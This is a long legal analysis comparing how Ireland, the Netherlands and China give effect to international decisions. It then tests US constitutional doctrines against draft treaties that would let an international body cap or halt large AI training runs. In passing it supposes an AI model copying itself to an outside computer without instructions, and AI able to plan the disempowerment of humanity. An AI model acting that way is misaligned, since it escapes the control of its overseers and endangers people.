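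The Act works like domestic confirmation, except that a judge decides instead of a minister. The High Court can refuse to enforce an award that goes too far, but not because the award is expensive or unwise. A refusal could put Ireland in breach of its treaties, and Gupta lists this among the questions still open when the bill reached parliament. The investor might also try to enforce the award against Irish state property in another country, whose courts would not apply the Irish Act.

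The Act also lets the foreign minister add other investment agreements by order. The order takes effect without a vote, but either chamber can annul it within 21 sitting days. The Government of Ireland's *Arbitration (Amendment) Bill signed into law* (2026) mentions agreements with Chile, Mexico, Singapore and Vietnam. Ministers can now extend the safeguard to tribunals that did not exist when parliament approved it. The Act gives the Dáil no say over the Joint Committee's interpretations, so it leaves Hogan's third concern largely unanswered.

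Foreign minister Helen McEntee announced that she would move ahead with ratification. Western People's *Agreement reached on hearing over EU-Canada trade dispute* (2026) reported that Lynn Boylan, a member of the European Parliament for Sinn Féin, and her assistant Sárán Fogarty asked the courts to stop this. The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing Sinn Féin MEP’s challenge to EU-Canada free trade* (2026) reported that the High Court began hearing the case in late October. Like the voters who challenged the Lisbon Treaty, Irish citizens can sue before a treaty takes effect. Timing matters because, as Hogan noted, CETA would become an obligation of EU membership once every country had ratified it, and the Irish constitution protects such obligations from challenge.

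### The Dutch constitution's open door

The Dutch Parliament approved CETA by an ordinary majority in July 2022, four months before the Irish judgment. Article 92 of the Dutch constitution allows a treaty to give legislative, executive and judicial powers to international institutions. Article 91 requires a treaty that conflicts with the constitution to win two-thirds of the votes cast in each chamber. Parliament decides whether there is a conflict, because Article 120 bars courts from reviewing the constitutionality of treaties and Acts of Parliament.

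Articles 93 and 94 give some international rules direct effect. A treaty provision or a decision of an international institution binds everyone once the government has published it, if its content is suitable. Courts must set aside any Dutch law that conflicts with it, including a later Act of Parliament. A decision requiring governments to "reduce the use of dangerous solvents" would be too vague. A decision banning all use of T-40 after 1 March might well qualify if the treaty allowed the Commission to bind individuals.

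In 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court invalidated an exemption from the indoor smoking ban for small cafés without staff. A non-smokers' group had relied on the WHO's tobacco convention, which requires protection from smoke in indoor public places, and the court held that this provision was clear enough to apply directly. Parliament had approved the convention's text, but Article 94 of the Dutch constitution gives the same priority over domestic law to decisions that an international institution makes later.

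The same articles can also protect people from measures that a government adopts in response to the Security Council. In 2006 the Council called on states to prevent specialised teaching that could help Iran's nuclear programme. The Dutch government responded by restricting access to certain courses and nuclear sites for all Iranian nationals. Several people of Iranian origin sued, and in 2012 the Supreme Court found the restriction discriminatory under a human rights treaty. Because the Council had left states to choose their methods, the government could not rely on the resolution to justify the restriction.

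For a critic concerned about sovereignty, the Dutch system is the most troubling in Europe, because parliament cannot override a directly effective decision by passing a new statute. Congress was able to do so in the case of Rhodesian chrome.

### China's notices and reviews

China's constitution sets out who makes treaties but not what force they have in domestic law. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the full congress's annual sessions, ratifies the most important treaties. Some statutes, such as the Civil Procedure Law, require courts to apply a treaty when it differs from Chinese law. In other fields, the state usually passes or amends a domestic law.

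China's Law on Foreign Relations, in force since 1 July 2023, adds general limits. Treaties must not conflict with the constitution, and carrying them out must not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. The second limit is broader than Ireland's protection of its constitutional order, since a government could say that almost any unwelcome decision harms the public interest. A judge decides whether the limit applies in Ireland, while mainly political bodies decide in China.

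The same law requires the state to carry out binding Security Council sanctions. The foreign ministry publishes a notice, and then ministries and provincial governments act within their own powers. People and organisations in China must not violate the sanctions. A Chinese trader learns of the new rule from a national notice, but under the law that notice is not a fresh decision about whether to apply the sanctions. China could have vetoed them in the Security Council. The sovereignty objection is weak for a state with a veto, at least until it wants to end sanctions that another permanent member supports.

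In Hong Kong, which has its own legal system, a 1997 ordinance requires the Chief Executive to make regulations when the foreign ministry in Beijing instructs Hong Kong to apply UN sanctions. The regulations can create crimes, and the city's legislature cannot amend or repeal them. This shifts power from the legislature to Beijing and the Chief Executive, within the country, as much as to the Security Council.

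A mainland Chinese company that objected to the sanctions would have few options. Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute, and the law on suits against the government excludes acts of state in foreign affairs. The company could challenge a particular penalty, for example by arguing that its cargo was not on the banned list. Certain state bodies can ask the Standing Committee to review lower-ranking regulations, but citizens can only suggest a review. The Standing Committee also has the final say on whether a treaty it has ratified fits the constitution. The accountability objection applies strongly here, but mostly to China's own institutions, since voters cannot remove the national leaders who approve the sanctions.

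The table compares the main rules. The EU row covers the EU's own agreements with outside countries and bodies, not the powers its members have given it.

| Constitution | What may be transferred | By what majority | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Defined, revocable powers; parliament must keep substantial decisions, including each deployment of troops | Ordinary statute; for the EU, also the Bundesrat's consent, and two-thirds of both chambers if the Basic Law changes in substance | Federal Constitutional Court, including at a voter's request |
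| EU | Powers under international agreements that respect basic rights and the autonomy of EU law | Usually a qualified majority of member governments; unanimity on some subjects | Court of Justice, before or after the agreement takes effect |
| Ireland | Treaty commitments, but not a general power to make policy or near-automatic enforcement of CETA awards | Dáil majority if the treaty costs public money; an Act to change domestic law; a referendum to go further | High Court and Supreme Court, at any citizen's request |
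| Netherlands | Legislative, executive and judicial powers | Ordinary majority; two-thirds of votes cast in both chambers if the treaty conflicts with the constitution | Parliament; courts may not review the treaty's constitutionality |
| China | No express rule on transfers; treaties must not contravene the constitution | Majority of the Standing Committee for important treaties | The Standing Committee; no court can strike down a treaty or statute |

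## How would the objections apply to an international body that can halt AI training?

No international body can issue binding orders to stop, or not to start, training AI models above a stated size, so no court has ruled on such a body. Any answer has to rest on analogies with laws about trade, oil, drugs and chemicals. Those analogies suggest that the constitutional objections are weak if the body only certifies that a company has crossed a limit written by Congress, and much stronger if the body can lower the limit. They are strongest if it can stop all large training runs because it considers the risk too great.

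### Two draft treaties

Training an AI model means running a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until it performs well. More computing generally produces a more capable model. Two published drafts therefore limit how many operations, or single steps of arithmetic, training may use. The limits are powers of ten. For example, 10²⁴ is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

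Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote one draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task). The other draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft's introduction says that its writers "are not well-versed in international law".

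Both drafts ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require supervision above 10²². They cap post-training, the further training of an existing model, at 10²³. The drafts differ mainly in who controls these limits.

| | MIRI agreement | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The United States and China at first | Fifteen countries: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
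| Changing a limit | The technical staff propose a change; any Council member can veto it | The technical staff propose a change; a majority of Council members present and voting decides |
| Urgent changes | The Director-General acts alone for 30 days; after that the Council must approve | The same |
| Exemptions for safe uses | The technical staff grant them, subject to veto | Two-thirds of the Council must agree |
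| Can the United States block a change? | Yes | No; it has one vote in fifteen |
| Domestic law | Each country bans the runs and creates or empowers an agency | The same, with new statutes where penalties require them |

The draft treaty gives the permanent members of the UN Security Council guaranteed seats on its own fifteen-member Council, but no veto. Ten members must attend, so if only ten did and all voted, six countries could change a limit. An urgent change can take effect without a vote but lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, whereas the IEA's oil measures continue unless governments stop them. This difference makes the urgent power easier to defend, though a company with a training run in progress would still have to stop.

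MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, describes a Council that governs by unanimous consensus. Its members can veto any decision by the technical staff. This appears to include urgent changes, so the United States might be able to end an urgent change before the thirty days were up. But members can also veto relaxing a limit. If the United States accepted a stricter limit and later regretted it, China could refuse to raise the limit, just as a permanent member of the Security Council can prolong sanctions that have no end date.

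Both drafts would bind companies only indirectly, through each country's promise to prohibit the runs within its jurisdiction. In the United States, keeping that promise would probably take an Act of Congress, since lower courts doubt that a treaty alone can create crimes. The articles on training limits do not specify whether that Act should follow later changes automatically. But Congress would have no time to vote on a change that takes effect at once and may lapse within a month, so the United States could comply only if the Act contained a dynamic reference or gave an official power to issue an order within days.

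The drafts also differ on amendments. An amendment to the MIRI agreement takes effect once the Executive Council agrees, so an American representative and a Chinese counterpart could amend it without asking the Senate. In *NRDC v. EPA*, Judge Randolph saw a serious constitutional problem in letting an international body amend a treaty without the Senate's consent. Under the draft treaty, an amendment that the Council recommends takes effect unless a country rejects it within 90 days. A single rejection stops the amendment for every country, whereas under the WHO's health regulations, which have a similar procedure, a rejection exempts only the country that makes it.

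### A run of 5 × 10²³ operations

Suppose that Tamarack, an imaginary American company, plans a training run of 5 × 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, Tamarack would need about 800 H100s for a week. This is a modest run by industry standards, since training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about six times as much computing.

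If Tamarack is training a new model, its run falls between the two main limits, so it is legal with permission. If it is retraining a model that existed before the treaty took effect, both drafts count the run as post-training, and the run is five times over the post-training limit.

Under the draft treaty, the US government would send the international agency Tamarack's training code and an estimate of the computing involved. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, Tamarack could start training. The agency could extend this period as often as it liked, although governments could appeal against excessive delays.

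The MIRI agreement is stricter. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present at the data centre and approve a training run in writing before it begins. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Either country's inspectors "may withhold approval or require modifications", and the text does not limit their reasons to the use of unapproved techniques.

This permission step may be harder to defend in an American court than any change to the limits. The run needs China's consent, so the American veto does not help Tamarack, because an American official could not overrule a Chinese refusal. If Congress made it a crime to train without both signatures, Tamarack could rely on *Carter Coal*, in which the Supreme Court objected to producers regulating their own competitors. That precedent would fit Tamarack's case better than it fit Alder Coatings' case against the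 Solvents Commission, since Chinese companies compete with American ones to build the best models. Tamarack could also adapt Yoo's argument that foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention exercise federal power without a valid appointment. Those inspectors only search a plant, whereas the foreign officials here would decide whether it may operate.

China could even halt new American runs above 10²² operations without declaring an emergency, by telling its inspectors not to sign. The United States could do the same to China, which might discourage both from trying, but that would not improve Tamarack's legal position.

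### Certifying that a run crossed a fixed limit

Suppose instead that Congress writes the limit of 10²⁴ operations into a statute, with penalties, and the halt body only certifies that a run has exceeded it. Tamarack's final run, at 5 × 10²³, seems safe. But both drafts define a training run to include large searches in which a developer trains trial versions to find the best settings. If Tamarack had used 6 × 10²³ operations on trials, and the body added them to the final run, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁴, which is over the limit. Counting operations therefore takes some judgement, though much less than predicting an oil shortage.

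A nondelegation challenge would probably fail under the closest precedents, *The Brig Aurora* and *Currin v. Wallace*, in which Congress wrote the rule and left someone else to decide whether it applied. The major questions doctrine would not help Tamarack either, because the statute itself would set the limit and name the body.

These precedents fit less well because a certificate would concern one company. President Madison's finding in 1810 was about French policy and affected every merchant, while a certificate might send Tamarack's managers to prison. In that respect it is closer to the penalties the horse-racing Authority imposes. A federal agency can watch the same race video as the Authority and reach its own view, and an American agency could recount Tamarack's operations from its computer logs. If the certificate were final, Tamarack would have a good argument under the Appointments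 Clause, and a criminal court would probably refuse to let a foreign official decide whether a crime had occurred.

The sovereignty and accountability objections are both weak here because Congress chose the number and can change it, and voters know who voted for it. A critic might still dislike having foreign inspectors in an American data centre, but that complaint is about access and would apply equally to a treaty that only allowed them to watch.

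### Lowering the limit

Now suppose the statute bans any run above "the limit in force under the treaty". Tamarack has all its permissions and starts its run on a Monday. On Wednesday the Director-General cuts the limit to 10²³ because a new technique has made small runs more powerful, and Tamarack must then stop its run or commit a crime.

The case for this power is serious because research cited by Scher and colleagues suggests that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations two years from now could achieve what would take 9 × 10²⁴ today. Both drafts restrict research to slow this progress, but if the restrictions failed, a fixed limit would allow more dangerous models every year.

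American law has two close parallels, though apparently neither has been tested in court on this point. The Clean Air Act refers to later adjustments of the Montreal Protocol, and the DEA must control drugs that a UN commission adds to a treaty. But those drugs become illegal only after a WHO review and a DEA order, whereas the Director-General's cut would take effect on Wednesday without any such steps.

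The Director-General could also make a very large cut, because the articles on training limits set no minimum. The only condition for an urgent change is that "inaction poses a security risk". By contrast, when the Supreme Court let the President adjust tariffs in *J.W. Hampton*, Congress had capped each change at 50% and told him what to calculate. A court applying the lenient intelligible-principle test might still find enough guidance in the treaty's aim of preventing superintelligence. That aim would probably not satisfy a court applying the private nondelegation doctrine if no American official could reject the change.

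Under the MIRI agreement, an American official could veto the cut. If the official didn't, the government could argue that it had approved the cut, much as the FCC approves telephone charges by leaving them unchanged for fourteen days. This argument would be strongest if an official had to study each proposal before it took effect. It is weaker for urgent changes, since a veto in the second week would not restore the days that Tamarack had lost. Under the draft treaty, other countries could outvote the United States, and the law's defenders would have to persuade a court to treat the international body like a federal agency.

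The Appointments Clause raises a similar problem, because the Director-General would decide what counts as a federal crime. The United States and China would jointly choose the Director-General under the MIRI agreement, and two-thirds of the Council would under the draft treaty. The President could not unilaterally dismiss that person under either document, which is the loss of control that Ku warned about.

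A statute that expressly adopted future limits would largely answer an objection based on the major questions doctrine. If the statute instead only directed the government to "implement" the treaty, Tamarack could argue that Congress had never clearly approved a tenfold cut.

The MIRI agreement would also let American voters hold their President responsible for a stricter limit, since the President could have stopped it. Under the draft treaty, a President who was outvoted could blame the other countries.

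For most other countries, the MIRI agreement is the more troubling draft. Countries outside the Executive Council can recommend changes to the agreement but cannot vote on the limits or on amendments. Germany, for instance, would have to obey whatever the United States and China decided. Its Federal Constitutional Court does not let an international body enlarge its own powers, and has refused to treat the German parliament's silence as consent to some changes in the EU treaties. Germany could probably defend the draft treaty more easily at home, because it could win a seat on the Council and could block any amendment.

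### Halting all large runs

Both drafts contain a version of the broadest power. *Article IV* of the draft treaty lets the agency pause "a training run or class of training runs" if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour. The pause lasts until the agency considers it safe to continue. The MIRI agreement gives its technical staff the same power, subject to a veto. The articles do not define a worrying ability or set an end date. If the class included every run above 10²² operations, Tamarack would have to stop even though it had obeyed every limit and its own model was harmless.

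A defender could describe such a statute as contingent legislation. Congress would write the halt, the penalties and the exceptions, and the body would decide only when the halt began. On this view, the power to halt training involves less delegation than the power to lower the limit, because the body writes no part of the rule. *Field v. Clark* supports this argument because the President in that case had to judge whether foreign duties were "unreasonable". *Currin* also supports it, because the tobacco growers needed no reason for their vote.

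But the growers were voting on a rule for their own markets, and they could at most decline federal inspection. An international body that can halt AI training would decide whether a whole industry in another country could continue its main work. A law that requires training to stop when the body considers the risk unacceptable would leave the body to decide how much danger to accept for how much benefit, and people elect legislatures to make that kind of choice.

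The most dangerous nondelegation precedent for the law is *Panama Refining*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a provision of a 1933 statute because Congress had let the President ban oil shipments without explaining when he should. That statute pursued many economic aims, while a treaty against superintelligence has one main purpose, which a court could use as guidance. But the law could also be harder to defend, because it would give power to an international body rather than an elected President.

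Security Council sanctions are a closer parallel in practice. The Council has no numerical test for a threat to peace, it can leave sanctions in place indefinitely, and the United States has accepted this power since 1945. But the United States can veto new sanctions, and they bind Americans only after the President issues an order about foreign dealings. A halt to domestic training would lack that foreign connection, and the United States would have no veto under the draft treaty. The WHO's Director-General also relies on personal judgement to declare emergencies, but the recommendations that follow are only advice.

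The appointments objection is also strongest here, because an international official would make a judgement normally left to the President or a federal agency. Under the MIRI agreement, an American veto could end the halt, though new runs would still need Chinese signatures. Under the draft treaty, a halt could continue against the wishes of the President, Congress and most American voters.

A halt might not need an American law or order. The MIRI agreement allows chips with remote controls that let the Executive Council disable any chips whose use it cannot verify. The United States would have to agree to a shutdown, since the Council acts by consensus. But if a court later held the shutdown unlawful, the government might not be able to restart the chips without China's cooperation.

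### Home, cost, time and doubt

Most of the powers that American courts have upheld in this area concern trade across borders. In *Curtiss-Wright*, the Supreme Court upheld the President's wide discretion over arms sales to countries at war. But Tamarack's training run might involve only American staff and equipment, and a ban backed by prison would fall within the core of legislative power that Justice Thomas would not let Congress delegate. The government could reply that a dangerous model trained in Texas might harm people everywhere, and that China will stop only if American companies do. That argument is a good reason to allow a treaty, and *Missouri v. Holland* supports Congress's power to carry one out domestically. But the argument does not show that an international body may decide when the ban applies.

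Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI and impose losses on industry and financial markets. They suggest that the government could use its power of compulsory purchase to bring large groups of chips into monitored sites, which would require paying the owners. Such high costs would make a court more likely to apply the major questions doctrine and demand clear authorization, though they would not in themselves make the delegation unconstitutional.

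The agreement has no end date, and its drafters expect a halt might last decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have shown for several years that they can make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. By then, few of the politicians who approved the agreement would still be in office.

Leaving would also be hard. Both drafts let a country withdraw on twelve months' notice, as the IEA does, but it must first hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. If it later appears to be building superintelligence, other countries may sabotage or attack its facilities. Hathaway's reply to the sovereignty objection, that states can take their consent back, is much less convincing here. Congress could make training legal again by statute, as it did with Rhodesian chrome, but if the country had already given up its chips, Tamarack might have none left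 to train on. The German court's rule that the state must be able to take its powers back would also be hard to satisfy.

Deciding to halt AI training requires a more contested judgement than measuring oil supplies does. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that recent research does not support such fears. They expect authoritarian governments to break any agreement while the United States keeps it.

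People who take the danger seriously also disagree about what to do. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-wide disaster at 10 to 25%. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first.

Expert disagreement about the dangers of AI does not prevent Congress from acting. Legislatures often regulate dangers that experts dispute, and waiting for certainty could be fatal if the harm is irreversible. However, the disagreement strengthens the accountability objection. Voters may reasonably let specialists determine the size of an oil shortage, but they have less reason to let specialists decide whether to halt AI training when specialists who agree about the facts disagree about how much risk to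 accept.

McBride and Thierer also argue that limits on AI could restrict speech protected by the First Amendment, an objection that would remain even if an American official had the final say. The argument is stronger against the ban in both drafts on teaching or publishing certain research than against a limit on computing. The Director-General could widen that ban for thirty days. Scher and colleagues note that American courts never settled a similar question about nuclear secrets, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works. If the First Amendment forbids the drafts' ban, Congress cannot impose it, with or without a treaty.

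### Would existing American statutes be enough?

A President who wanted to obey a halt order tomorrow would have little to work with. The commentary on the MIRI agreement lists several American laws as precedents or possible tools, but they mostly control the spread of information and goods:

- Export rules require a licence to share controlled technology with foreigners, even inside the United States.
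- Arms-trade regulations restrict exports of military and some civilian technology.
- The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors to disclose or use what they describe in a patent application.
- The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapons and materials.

None of these would clearly stop Tamarack, which can train a model without exporting anything, filing a patent or using nuclear data.

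The statutes on sanctions do not fit well either. If the Security Council itself ordered a halt, the President could try to use the United Nations Participation Act, but its sanctions power would be hard to apply to purely domestic training. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is about foreign property and transactions. A government lawyer might argue that it applies because Tamarack's chips came from Taiwan or some of its investors were foreign, but that would be a weak basis for closing down a domestic industry, especially after the Supreme Court refused in *Learning Resources* to find a power to impose tariffs in the Act's general wording.

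The President would therefore probably need a new statute to stop purely domestic training. The commentary's own examples support this, since Congress passed an implementing law for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998 and amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol.

### Proposals that keep the power at home

The US government shows no sign of wanting an international body that can halt AI training. President Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), although his summit with President Xi had made some progress. Amodei credits the White House with taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline would let the two governments exchange warnings, but it would not give anyone power over training.

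Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

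Amodei's essay of November 2026 proposes binding American rules. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies, and to let the government block training that it considers too risky. He would also set a "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help develop its successor. *AI*, a technology newsletter, reports that Anthropic already observes a 14-day wait (Parekh, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* reports that the plan was received coolly outside the company (Terry, 2026).

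Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their bill would ban AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Individuals who break the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

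Under either proposal, Tamarack would answer to American officials whom the President appoints and whose decisions American courts can review, so the sovereignty and private nondelegation objections would disappear and the Appointments Clause would pose no special difficulty. The ordinary nondelegation objection would remain. Under Amodei's plan, Congress would need to tell the government what makes training too risky, though courts have accepted very general guidance. The Sanders-Casar pause leaves less to officials at the start, because Congress imposes it, but it could last indefinitely if the new agency never finished its rules. Defendants might also object that they could not know in advance whether a system would match human ability. A limit measured in operations largely avoids that problem.

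When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill in September, it was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Trump has resisted stronger oversight and could veto the bill.

A purely American halt would also leave foreign developers free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Sanders and Casar partly address this by making it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. But China is unlikely to stop its own companies unless it can check that American companies have stopped too, and it may want a say in when they can start again.

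## How could a halt law be drafted to meet the objections, and at what cost?

A halt law would be an American statute that makes a halt body's decisions binding on companies such as Tamarack. Its drafters could answer most of the constitutional objections by letting the President refuse any halt, but other countries would then have less reason to believe that American companies would stop when theirs do. Most of the other safeguards would delay a halt, and if a law used all of them, the halt might come too late to matter.

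### Leaving the body to find facts

Congress could write the conditions for a halt and let the international body determine whether they have occurred. For example, the statute might ban all training above 10²² operations for 60 days if the body certifies that an AI model has copied itself to an outside computer without instructions. Because Congress wrote the rule, the nondelegation and accountability objections would be weak, as they are when the body certifies that a training run has crossed a fixed limit. The sovereignty objection remains, since a foreign finding would still turn lawful American training into a crime. The appointments problem also remains if no American official can check the finding.

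The main drawback is inflexibility. Conditions Congress wrote in 2027 would not cover a danger nobody had imagined by then. If the treaty allowed halts on broader grounds than the statute, the United States would break the treaty whenever the body ordered a halt outside the statute's conditions. But other countries could read the statute and know in advance which halts would take effect in American law.

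### Presidential confirmation

The statute could instead give the President 48 hours to confirm or reject each halt, with a written finding that it meets a standard set by Congress. US quarantine law already pairs a WHO declaration with a decision by American officials. Requiring confirmation would largely meet the private nondelegation and appointments objections, let the country decide for itself within days, and let voters hold the President responsible for the decision.

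Congress would still have to supply the standard, since the industry codes in *Schechter* failed even though the President approved each one. A standard would also make it harder for a President to misuse the power. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, argues that President Trump has used emergency declarations to get around Congress. On his first day back in office, Trump declared an energy emergency on the ground that the country produced too little energy, but his administration also tried to block wind power. A President might confirm a halt mainly to hurt a company he disliked, though this would be harder if every halt covered the whole industry.

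The drafters must also decide what happens if the President does nothing for 48 hours. If inaction counts as refusal, a halt could fail just because officials missed the deadline. In 2018, a national emergency concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months because the renewal notice came late, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. If inaction counts as consent, the law's defenders would struggle to show that anyone had examined the halt.

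### An American veto abroad

A U.S. veto in the halt body adds no delay, because the United States can block a halt at the vote that would order it. The veto meets the sovereignty objection to new halts and, if the votes are public, the accountability objection too.

A veto is harder to defend in court than confirmation, because a delegate who votes in an international meeting is not clearly applying American law. Drafters could combine the two by requiring the President to decide the American vote in writing, under a standard set by Congress. Under the statute, a written yes would also serve as the domestic order, so the halt could bind Tamarack within minutes of the vote.

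The drawback is that China would want a veto as well, and perhaps other countries would too. A halt would then be hardest to order against the country whose company had caused the danger. Each halt would also need a fixed end date, or a single veto could prolong it.

### Why one chamber of Congress cannot stop a halt

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a halt law cannot let the House or the Senate cancel a halt by majority vote.

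Jagdish Rai Chadha stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. In 1974 an immigration judge found that deportation would cause him extreme hardship and let him stay. The statute allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule such decisions. In December 1975 the House overruled the decisions on Chadha and five other people without a debate or a recorded vote, and before members had a printed text of the resolution.

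The U.S. Supreme Court held that the House had in effect made law, because its vote changed the legal rights of people outside Congress. Under the Constitution, Congress can make law only if both chambers pass the same measure and send it to the President, who may sign or veto it. A vote by one chamber to end a training halt would change Tamarack's rights in the same way. A vote by both chambers would also be unconstitutional if they did not send the measure to the President.

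Under *Currin v. Wallace*, Congress could let tobacco growers decide whether a federal rule applied to their market. It could not give the House of Representatives the same power, because the Constitution prescribes how Congress must act and has no such rules for tobacco growers.

Congress can still pass resolutions without sending them to the President, but they have no legal force. In June 2026 both chambers passed one directing Trump to remove American forces from hostilities with Iran, by 50 to 48 in the Senate. It did not need the President's signature and did not have the force of law (McDaniel, *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war*, 2026). A White House official said it had "no significance" (ABC News, *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*, 2026).

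### How often has Congress ended an emergency?

The remaining option is a joint resolution, which goes to the President like any bill. Congress can promise to vote on one quickly. The best test of how such promises work is the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which governs the emergencies that presidents declare. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), a committee has 15 days to report a resolution ending an emergency, and the chamber should vote within three more days. The other chamber then has the same 18 days.

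The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the President's agreement. Congress had to amend the Act after *Chadha*, and since 1985 a President who wants to keep an emergency in force has been able to veto a resolution ending it.

Presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the Act by June 2026, according to the Brennan Center, and Trump declared another that August in an order that the White House published as *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* put the number still in force at 48. By February 2025 members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies. Only one had become law, and it ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, three years after Trump declared it. No other appears to have become law since.

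In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end Trump's emergency at the southern border. He vetoed both resolutions, and neither override attempt won the necessary two-thirds. In October 2025 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to end the emergency behind his tariffs on Canada, but BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that House leaders could block a vote under new rules. A promised timetable for a vote therefore offers little assurance, because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own procedures and a simple majority can suspend the timetable. The House also did this for the border emergency in 2019 and the COVID-19 emergency in 2021.

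The House ban on tariff votes ended in February 2026, when three Republicans joined the Democrats in voting against extending it (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). The next day the House passed *H. J. Res. 72* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would end the Canada emergency. The vote was 219 to 211, far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and the resolution still needed Senate approval and Trump's signature (Fortune, 2026). The Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources*, not the resolution, brought down the tariffs that month.

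This record is bad news for a halt law that relies on Congress to end a halt the President supports.

### A halt that lapses

Drafters can avoid the veto problem by making the halt end unless Congress acts. For example, the halt could bind Tamarack at once but lapse after 30 days unless Congress passes a law to extend it. Either chamber could then end the halt by declining to vote for an extension, which would lawfully give each chamber much of the power that the U.S. Supreme Court took away in *Chadha*. The Court mentioned time limits in that case as a proper means of control, and quoted James Madison's prediction that Congress would limit laws so as "to require renewal instead of repeal".

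This is a strong answer to the accountability objection, because members of Congress must openly support a long halt or let it end. It also limits any loss of sovereignty to a month. It does not settle whether the body's decision can bind anyone during that month. A judge who thought the law gave legislative power to foreigners would probably still object if the power were temporary. Tamarack would also lose a month's work whatever Congress did. If it broke the ban on day 10, prosecutors could still charge it after day 30, assuming the halt law copied the National Emergencies Act's clause preserving penalties incurred before an emergency ends. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* reprints that clause.

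Emergencies under the 1976 Act expire after a year, but the President can renew them alone, and the first on the Brennan Center's list, declared over Iran in November 1979, is still in force. The Act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on each emergency. The Congressional Research Service found that a Senate committee did this for the Iran emergency in two successive periods around 1980, but found no public record of another such discussion for about 25 years afterward. Because a duty to review is easy to ignore, the halt law should make the halt depend on a vote.

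Two bills contain wording that a halt law could adapt. The ARTICLE ONE Act, in a June 2026 draft on a U.S. House of Representatives (2026) website, would end a national emergency unless Congress enacted a renewal. H.R. 3908, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, would restrict new emergency declarations after Congress failed to approve the first. A halt law would need a similar restriction, or the international body could order a second halt on the day the first lapsed.

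Other countries would dislike this design. China would know from the start that the American halt would end within a month unless Congress and the President agreed to continue it, or two-thirds of both chambers overrode a veto. A 90-day period would reassure China more, but would leave Tamarack idle for longer without a vote by anyone it helped to elect.

### Fixed limits and quick votes

Congress could use a static reference for the training limits, so that a stricter limit set by the international body would not apply in the United States until Congress voted for it. President Bush did something similar when he tied the American diamond rules to the scheme's April 2003 text. A static reference removes almost all of the nondelegation, sovereignty and accountability objections, and it lets Tamarack know exactly what is legal.

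The delay matters less when AI progress is steady. If the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds a year, it falls by only about 10% in the 36 days that the two chambers would take under the timetable of the 1976 Act. After a sudden discovery, however, 36 days would be enough to finish many dangerous training runs. The larger risk is that Congress never votes, which would leave the United States in breach for as long as its limit stayed higher than everyone else's.

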